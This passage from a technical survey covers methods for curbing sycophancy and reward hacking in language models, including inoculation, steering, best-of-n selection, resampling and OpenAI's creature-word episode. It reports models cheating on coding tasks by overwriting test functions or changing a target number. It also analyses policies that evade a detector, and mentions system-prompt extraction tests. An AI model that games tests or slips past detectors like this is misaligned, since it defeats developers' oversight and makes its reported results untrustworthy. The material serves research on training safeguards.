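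*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness when the training prompts contained an invented word. Prompts with related cues still increased misbehaviour, even without the word. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), similarity in the model's internal activations is a better predictor of which prompts will do this than similarity in the text alone.

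Reinforcement learning may be less exposed to this problem because the model trains on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers, then restored the exact training prompt. 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit.

### Adding the trait to the activations

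*Preventative steering* replaces the instruction with a vector. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The vector **v** is a difference between average activations, like the direction in Yang and colleagues' probe. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the two averages come from answers that the model gives when instructed to show the trait and when instructed to suppress it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, write the change during fine-tuning as

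$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h+\epsilon\,\mathbf v,$$

where **h** is the activation at one layer and ε here sets the strength of the steering, not a limit. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the vector. (Subtracting it while the model runs is a separate method, a test-time correction.)

In one dimension, suppose fitting the data requires a trait level of 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own level to 1. If the vector adds ε to the trait level during training, the model fits the data when its own level is 1 − ε. At ε = 1 the weights need not change, and at ε = 2 training pushes the model's own level below where it started. Grant and colleagues found the same reversal in real models. Fine-tuning on bad data normally moved the activations towards the trait, but with the vector added, it moved them away.

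They also compared steering with inoculation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses written in an "evil" persona. To measure side effects, they used a version of the data in capital letters. Writing in capitals is a harmless habit, so a selective defence should let the model learn it.

| Outcome | No defence | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score, 0 to 100 | 91.9 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
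| Text in capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |

Both defences therefore blocked about half of the harmless learning too. Stronger settings stopped nearly all of the "evil" behaviour but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals. Inoculation alternated between three prompts here, which weakens it. On sycophantic data, a single fixed prompt left a score of 5.6, compared with 41.1 for three prompts and 94.1 without a defence.

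Steering has a clear advantage over inoculation when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already strongly "evil" and continued training it on similar data. Compared with undefended training, its final score was 61 points lower with steering but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation. Most of the sycophancy in the open models described earlier predated preference training, so this difference could matter in practice.

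Steering can also change other behaviour unintentionally. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinating responses. At the highest steering strength, the sycophancy measure was still 28% to 76%, down from at least 89%. Steering against hallucination left that trait at 70% or more but greatly increased refusals of harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B was 4.4% instead of 72.3%. Steering against sycophancy had smaller side effects, and attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so checking them would not have revealed these effects. Each result comes from a single run on data chosen to teach the trait, which is a harsher test than ordinary training data with a few bad examples.

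### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-conditioned training* keeps the faulty reward but adds a description of the evaluator to each prompt. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any described in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one-digit additions. A user proposes an answer, and the model must decide whether it is right. When the user is wrong, correcting them earns a reward of 1 and agreeing earns *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training.

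If those values are equally likely, agreement and correction both earn 1 on average, so the reward does not favour correction in a model that is not given *s*. A model that is given *s* should learn to correct the user when *s* is below 1. Harris and colleagues then tested each model with a label of zero.

| Training labels | Wrongly agrees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
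| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine runs learned to use the label and three remained sycophantic, a split the averages don't show. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Labels raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model had scored 82.0%, so they recovered less than half of the loss caused by the slanted data. Both experiments are small, and neither compares the method with inoculation or a penalty.

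### Assumptions, and when to repair the task instead

| Method | What the developer needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | a detector during reinforcement learning | few cheats get through, and enough good responses remain |
| Data filtering | one check of every example | later training does not teach the behaviour again |
| Inoculation prompting | a description of the behaviour | the model ties the behaviour to the request, and prompts in use do not resemble it |
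| Preventative steering | access to activations and a trait direction | the direction captures little besides the trait |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | a record of how lenient the evaluator was each time | the model generalises to a stricter evaluator than it has seen |

None of these methods corrects the reward itself. In the December benchmark, the model's code can overwrite the test function because it runs after the function is defined. Running the tests where that code cannot reach them would remove this loophole, with no detector errors and no need to choose λ. Khalifa and colleagues likewise recommend making test files read-only. In their task the problem file needs the same protection, since one model cheated by changing the target number. Developers should fix the reward first wherever possible, because cheating then earns nothing and they do not have to rely on any of the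 assumptions in the table.

A similar repair sometimes works for faulty training data. The arithmetic examples that taught Gemma to agree with everyone included only users who were right, so a developer can address the cause directly by adding examples in which the user is wrong and the response corrects them. But Wichers and colleagues point out that better supervision can be expensive or infeasible, especially as models begin to exceed human abilities. User approval is already difficult to fix, because a developer can give thumbs-up clicks less weight but cannot stop users from liking flattery.

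## Correcting behaviour while the model runs

A developer who cannot repair the reward, or has no time to retrain, can change what the trained model does with a *test-time intervention*, which corrects the model's behaviour as it answers without changing its weights. The developer can add an instruction, choose among several answers, reject flagged answers and sample again, or alter the model's activations.

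### An instruction in the system prompt

An instruction can be general ("if the user is mistaken, tell them so") or narrow, like OpenAI's instruction to its coding agent Codex not to use certain words for creatures. Given an instruction *s*, the finished model π₀ writes from π₀(y|s,x) instead of π₀(y|x). The developer can use the behaviour score beforehand to compare possible wordings, and no detector has to run while people use the model.

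That comparison needs a second test on new prompts, because the winning wording usually looks better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings on 200 prompts each, and every wording has a true sycophancy rate of 10%. The best of the 20 would score about 6% by luck alone, then about 10% on the new prompts.

OpenAI considers changes to the system prompt less effective than changes in training. It gives no figures for the prompt it changed in April 2025, so the size of the difference is unknown. OpenAI can also retrain its own models, while a business that builds on someone else's model may be able to change only the prompt.

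Instructions also tend to change behaviour they don't mention. In the tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad described earlier, prompts that warned only about users also made models less willing to accept a textbook's suggestion. Other messages can override an instruction. Businesses that use OpenAI's models can add their own message to every conversation, so OpenAI trains the models to obey the system prompt first, then the business, then the user. Its tests of this ordering include attempts by users to extract the system prompt or make the model say a forbidden phrase, and OpenAI noted regressions in gpt-5-main on these tests.

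### Choosing among several answers

If the developer has a behaviour score *d* for each answer, the natural target is a distribution that makes high-scoring answers rarer and otherwise stays close to the finished model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda d(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If 30% of answers are sycophantic and *d* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, λ = 1 lowers the share to 13.6% and λ = 2 lowers it to 5.5%.

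By the exact solution given earlier, training with a KL penalty and a reward of −λ*d* would ideally produce the same distribution as selection with the same penalty. (If the KL weight β is not 1, λ here is the penalty weight divided by β.) This is true even when the score is faulty. If a kind of flattery gets a low *d*, selection will favour it even though no model has learned to produce it.

The most common approximation is *best-of-n*. The model writes *n* answers and the developer releases the one with the best score, here the lowest *d*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Many papers gave the resulting KL divergence as exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this is an upper bound:

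$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_0)\ \le\ \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The bound is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 5.24 for 512. It can be far too high when the score has only two values. In the earlier example, choosing from four answers cut agreement with mistaken users from 54% to about 8%, and the true divergence was 0.47, compared with the bound of 0.64. The bound is nearly exact when the scores are finely graded and the model rarely repeats an answer, as with long replies.

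A small divergence can still carry a large risk. An answer can become at most *n* times as likely, because the developer can at most release it every time it turns up, but that is a big increase when *n* is large. Suppose that 1% of answers contain subtle flattery that the judge model rates as perfectly honest and scores above any honest answer. The developer then releases one of these answers 4% of the time when choosing from 4 answers, 15% when choosing from 16 and 99% when choosing from 512.

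### Reward hacking at inference time

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. In their definition, inference-time reward hacking begins when more selection still raises the measured score but lowers true quality. They also prove that, for best-of-n, average true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once.

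A hypothetical example shows how early true quality can start to fall. A detector ranks all the answers to a prompt from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). True quality equals this rank up to 0.95 and is zero above it, so the detector is right about 95% of the answers but completely wrong about the ones it ranks highest.

| Answers drawn | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
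| 8 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.04 |

Choosing from four answers gives the best quality, and choosing from 16 is worse than no selection at all. As the number of answers grows, quality rises and then falls only once, so a developer can look for the peak directly. Khalaf and colleagues compute it from a set of answers, collected once, that have both the detector's score and a trusted score, for example from a slower and better judge. Without a trusted score, the developer cannot tell where quality starts to fall, because the detector's own score improves with every row of the table.

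Khalaf and colleagues also recommend a softer method, picking answer *i* with probability proportional to exp(−λ*dᵢ*). The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as λ grows. In a simulation with 60,000 answers and a proxy that was wrong only about its top 5%, a well-tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward. When the proxy always opposed the true reward, the best λ was zero, which applies no correction.

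The same decline happens with real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers to reasoning problems with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose one. The correct answers are known, so true quality can be measured exactly. They then tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and its prediction error measures how unusual a new answer is.

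| Accuracy | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best number of answers | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 answers | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty, 512 answers | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues had trained the small network. On the other two sets, picking the most typical answer alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The penalty suits errors that are rare in the model's own output. If a model flatters people in most of its answers, flattery is typical, and a penalty on unusual answers would favour flattering ones.

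### Rejecting an answer and drawing again

A detector that only gives a yes or no can act as a gate. The model writes one answer, the developer releases it if the detector does not flag it, and otherwise the model tries again. (Accepting each answer with probability exp(−λ*d*) would produce the distribution π_λ exactly. Always rejecting flagged answers is the limit of a very large λ.)

Suppose that 30% of answers show the property, and that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 show the property and 30 of them get through. Of the other 700, 665 get through. The share among accepted answers is therefore 30/695, or 4.3%, and in general

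$$\frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h)+(1-b)(1-f)},$$

with *b*, *h* and *f* for the base rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate as before. The model needs 1,000/695 = 1.44 draws per accepted answer on average.

That is a large improvement, and it takes less than half an extra answer on average. The method also exploits the detector less than best-of-n does, because every unflagged answer becomes 1.44 times as likely, whatever its exact score. Answers that fool the detector therefore rise from 3% of the output to 4.3%, and no further.

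But the calculation treats all prompts alike, and real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the model always agrees with the user on 30% of prompts and never does on the rest. The overall rates are unchanged. On the prompts where the model always agrees, the detector rejects about nine answers before accepting one, which is also sycophantic. Resampling therefore leaves 30% of answers sycophantic and takes an average of 3.7 draws per prompt.

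The detector's misses can also cluster. Suppose it catches everything on nine prompts out of ten and nothing on the tenth, while the model shows the property in 30% of answers to each. The overall rate looks even better than before, at 3.1%. But on the tenth prompt, 31% of released answers show the property, slightly more than without any correction, because the false alarms remove only honest answers. If the tenth prompt stands for people who describe a delusion as fact, the correction does not help them, despite the low average.

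Limiting the number of draws helps when the model always answers a prompt sycophantically. With a limit of four, the detector flags all four answers to such a prompt 66% of the time, whereas under the original assumptions this happens on fewer than 1% of prompts. When all four are flagged, the developer can send a fixed reply or pass the question to another model. The limit doesn't help on prompts where the detector misses sycophancy, because the sycophantic answers pass. To find these prompts, the developer has to draw many answers to each prompt during testing and have people check the ones that pass.

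### Changing the activations

*Activation steering* intervenes before there is an answer to judge. The usual direction **v** is the one already described for probes, the average activation on examples that show the property minus the average on matching examples that do not. The developer adds a multiple of it to the activation **h** at one layer, for each token:

$$ \mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha\,\mathbf v.$$

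A negative α reduces the property. Preventative steering makes this change only during training, but here the developer keeps it in place for as long as they want the correction. Li, Patel and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), and others have since extended it to traits such as sycophancy.

Two papers find the direction in other ways. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a trained probe. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) compares the activations for a full prompt with those for the same prompt without the words that pushed the model most strongly towards its answer.

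Steering resembles the selection formula when developers add α**v** just before the model computes its token scores. This multiplies each token's probability by exp(α⟨**u**,**v**⟩), up to normalisation, where **u** holds that token's output weights. Developers usually steer at earlier layers, where no such formula applies and no bound like log *n* limits the change.

A constant vector also shifts activations that needed no correction. Suppose the component along **v** averages 4 when the model is about to agree with a mistaken user and 1 when it is about to correct one. Subtracting 3 lowers the 4 to 1, as intended, but it also lowers the 1 to −2, a value the model may rarely have produced in training. This is one way steering can damage unrelated abilities, and a stronger vector makes the damage worse.

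#### Choosing the layer and the strength

The strength α has no natural unit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers against sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, uses a coefficient of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead reports strength relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer, and proposes a procedure for choosing it:

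1. Pick the layer at which steering moves the behaviour most on validation data.
2. At that layer, test strengths between −2 and 2 on three general benchmarks, and discard any that may lower accuracy by more than a set budget.
3. Keep the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour.
4. Fix both choices and test them on new data.

Raj applied this to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions, but the limits on lost accuracy were harder to keep. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both tests on new data, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five.

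The one-point result probably overstates the damage. A setting passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval stays within budget, and each benchmark has at most 1,500 new questions. If steering changed 6% of the answers, equally often for better and for worse, the lower end would typically fall more than a point below zero even with no real loss of accuracy. However, Raj found that settings that passed could still impair abilities outside the three benchmarks, and that effects measured on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free text.

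Steering one behaviour also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three models. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so two directions that look unrelated can still interfere. The side effects were still largely predictable by other means. The paper's method ranks them and predicts, before deployment, whether each of the other behaviours will become stronger or weaker.

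#### When steering works

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used steering to try to strengthen 53 traits in two open models. They call a trait *natural* if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little, *steerable* if steering brings it out, and *intractable* if steering fails.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
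| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models, while all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural. This is only indirect evidence for a developer who wants to reduce a trait, because Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 has little room to rise even if steering could lower it substantially, so the "natural" label doesn't show whether steering could reduce the trait. The audit does show that results depend heavily on the model. The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A full search took roughly 10 to 13 hours on one GPU for each trait.

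A developer might want to correct two behaviours at once, such as sycophancy and hallucination, but this is also risky. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors together in Qwen3-8B, 40 of the 171 pairs weakened both traits, and all 40 consisted of two steerable traits.

A change in behaviour after steering does not prove that the fitted direction caused it. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, examined a method that replaces the vector with a *conceptor*, a matrix *C* that picks out the directions in which activations vary when a trait is present. The method measures how far an activation lies from the trait's average **m**, shrinks that deviation along those directions, and doubles the result:

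$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf m+2\,(I-C)(\mathbf h-\mathbf m).$$

If the filter shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size, the doubling takes it to 1.8 times its original size. With the original settings, the method enlarged deviations in every direction for all 21 combinations of three models and seven traits. Razdan and Balamurugan then removed *C* and kept everything else. Of 480 pairs of responses on four traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, 285 differed in wording, but the filter did not consistently reduce the traits further. The average differences ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero.

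The intervals are wide enough to hide a modest effect, and language models did the grading. Still, comparing the filter only with the unmodified model would have made any effect of the centring and doubling look like an effect of the filter. The equivalent check for an ordinary steering vector is to compare it with a random vector of the same length. Raj's learned directions did much better than random ones, so the direction seems to matter for simple steering.

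*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Activation steering could express the target concept more strongly than prompting could, but every activation method that outdid the main prompting method in this way also caused more side effects overall. Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. The study tested adding concepts to a model's output, and removing flattery may be different, but the results are a good reason to try an instruction before steering.

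### When to correct at run time

| Correction | Extra work per answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a few more tokens to read | other messages can override it |
| Best-of-n | *n* answers and *n* scores | finds the detector's mistakes as *n* grows |
| Resampling | 0.44 more answers in the example, plus the scoring | prompts on which the model or detector always fails |
| Steering | one addition per token | changes in abilities nobody tested |

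A run-time correction is the better choice when the problem is urgent. It is also easier to undo. A developer can delete an instruction that makes the model rude, but a penalty with the same effect has already changed the weights. A run-time correction can also vary from person to person, which avoids the expense of training a separate model for each. A novelist who wants harsh criticism and a patient who has just had bad news can use the same model with different instructions, a different λ or a different steering strength.

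The delay depends on the method. With best-of-n, the model can generate its answers in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest answer and then for the scoring. With resampling, the model generates answers one at a time, and in the example 31% of users wait for a second answer and 9% for a third. If the detector needs the complete answer, neither method can show the user text as the model writes it. If the model takes actions, the check also has to come before the action, because resampling can't undo an action such as deleting a file.

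A bigger problem is that the correction exists only where someone has installed it, so a fix in a chat product doesn't help a business that uses the same model with its own prompt. Anyone who runs an open model, or a developer who later wants to save money, can leave out the instruction, the detector or the vector. Steering depends most on the specific model, since a new version needs a new vector and perhaps a different layer to apply it to.

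A developer can keep a correction that works by training it into the model. *Rejection sampling*, in the sense used for training, draws a set of answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests comparing the result with a model fine-tuned on randomly picked answers. If the selected answers don't produce a better model, the score used to select them adds nothing. The fine-tuned model needs no detector at run time, but it has also learned from every bad answer the detector missed.

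## When the model satisfies the score and misses the aim

A model can also learn a habit that no detector was built to find, because a reward meant for something else happens to favour it. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to one reward and how it responded.

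### Tracing the goblins

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time. Both words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

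This time it found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. The setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

The prompt could explain part of this difference. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that did not. Comparing outputs within a task kept the subject the same. A fantasy story is more likely to mention goblins than an answer to a tax question, and the two may earn different rewards for other reasons. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality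 stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher than those without.

Training on such a reward should make the words more common, by the covariance rule described earlier. The comparison does not prove that the word itself raised the reward, since outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the output would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI reports no such test.

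The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the prompt over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The company also reuses outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so each round of training could pass the habit to the next. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

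OpenAI made three corrections, each at a different point.

| Correction | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the reward | later training no longer favours creature words | finished models, and the text they had already written |
| Filtering the training data | fine-tuning no longer passes the habit on | finished models |
| An instruction in Codex | what GPT-5.5 writes in that product | the weights of GPT-5.5 |

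In mid-March 2026 the company had also retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the first two corrections came too late for it. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want it to mention goblins. The company does not report how much each correction reduced the mentions, or how often a model trained without the reward mentions creatures.

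### Three failures

The goblin example combines two failures. In *substitution*, the model raises the score in a way the designer didn't intend, here by using creature words instead of a generally nerdy manner. In *spread*, a behaviour appears outside the condition in which training rewarded it. A third failure, *overcorrection*, occurs when the model overshoots the target and develops the opposite fault.

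| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | the score improves while an independent check of the aim stays flat | compare high- and low-scoring outputs to the same task, then repair the score |
| Overcorrection | the behaviour score nears zero while accuracy or justified agreement falls | score both faults, and lower λ or stop earlier |
| Spread | the behaviour's rate changes on prompts outside the intended condition | track both kinds of prompt during training, remove the reward, and filter data that the model wrote |

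Spread can be welcome, as when a developer penalises flattery on a few thousand training prompts and wants the change to reach every other prompt. When it is unwelcome, removing the reward may not be enough, because the training data may already contain the behaviour. Yang and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to score training datasets as well as models. In two of three model families, the preference data scored about as high for sycophancy on average as the supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that models may be exposed to the most sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning, and that correcting only the preference stage may be insufficient.

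### Why a heavier penalty does not stop substitution

Suppose training can reach policies A, B and C from the discussion of penalty weights, and also a new policy D (not the intermediate policy called D earlier). Policy D does the task as well as A and shows the property just as often, but in a form that the detector mostly misses.

| Policy | Task score | True rate | Measured rate | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 20 |
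|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −5.20 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.46 | −1.24 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 | **0.785** | **0.71** | 0.20 |

D totals 0.80 − 0.03λ and B totals 0.76 − 0.10λ. D is therefore ahead by 0.04 + 0.07λ, which is positive at every λ, and a heavier penalty increases the incentive to choose D over B. C overtakes D only when λ exceeds 0.20/0.01 = 20, and C's task score is a quarter lower than D's. A weight of 20 is also impractical with a real detector, since a false alarm rate of 5% would deduct an average of one point from a harmless response. Setting a limit does not help either, because D meets a limit of 5% and has the highest task score of the policies that do.

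A better detector does help. If it measured D's rate as *m*, B would win whenever λ(*m* − 0.10) > 0.04. No weight makes B win unless *m* exceeds 0.10, so the detector has to catch more than a third of D's bad responses. At λ = 0.5, it has to catch more than 60%.

A developer who ends up with D sees the measured rate fall from 30% to 3% at no cost to the task. Both honest alternatives cost something, so a result this good is a reason to read some of the responses. (Training can also make the detector itself less accurate.)

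*Better Call Reward* (2026) showed the same pattern in a real training run, using a proxy reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legal vocabulary. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The true reward never collapsed, so a developer waiting for a collapse would have noticed nothing. The correlation between the two rewards was more informative because it stayed around zero during the run.

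### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible at all for a better proxy score to mean a worse result. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

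where *J* is a policy's average total reward. B and D are such a pair. At λ = 0.5 their measured totals are 0.71 and 0.785, but with the true rates D would total only 0.65.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change that raises it can lower the true total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a robot that cleans the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless as long as they matter less together than any single thing the proxy includes. A sycophancy detector that detects only flattering phrases and misses one-sided arguments would probably fail that condition.

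For policies that choose at random, which include language models, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable over the full set of policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so two different rewards correspond to two directions in the space of those frequencies. Unless the directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and such small changes are possible when a policy chooses at random. The result still holds if only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. Over a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

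The proof covers finite environments and uses a strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable even if training would never find the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on dishes and very well on the true reward. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

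*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A model that starts as A and becomes D is not hacking by that standard, because its true total is unchanged. But the developer added the penalty to reduce the property, and the property is as common as before.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

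The same linear picture explains why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats the set of achievable action frequencies as a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, both rewards rise. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

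Suppose the proxy and the true reward are vectors of length 1, 60° apart. In the interior, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. At a face, the path turns by 45°. If it turns away from the true reward, the angle between them becomes 105° and the true reward falls by 0.26 per unit, but if it turns towards the true reward, the angle becomes 15° and the true reward rises by 0.97 per unit. The proxy's gain falls to 0.71 per unit either way, so a developer who sees only the proxy cannot distinguish the two cases.

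Their early-stopping rule therefore stops in both. If the developer believes that the angle is at most θ, training should end at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert .$$

Here η is the vector of action frequencies, and the left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. In the example, the threshold is sin 60° = 0.87, and 0.71 is below it.

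Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and proxy. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of them. Early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. Nobody can compute η exactly for a large model, and θ would be a guess. In practice, a good time to check the true aim is when gains on the proxy slow.

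### How much optimisation a score can take

The experiment with a "gold" reward model from 2022, described earlier, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Let δ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score follows

$$\delta\,(a-b\,\delta)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad \delta\,(a-b\log\delta)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

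with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n* the peak is at δ = *a*/2*b*, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance.

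Random noise alone would not produce this decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a detector that consistently overrates one type of answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

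Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)} .$$

The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If the law held exactly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise log *M* from 8.0 to 12.6 but increase the attainable gain by only about 25%. A developer with a hundred times as many labels can therefore train only a little harder against the resulting score.

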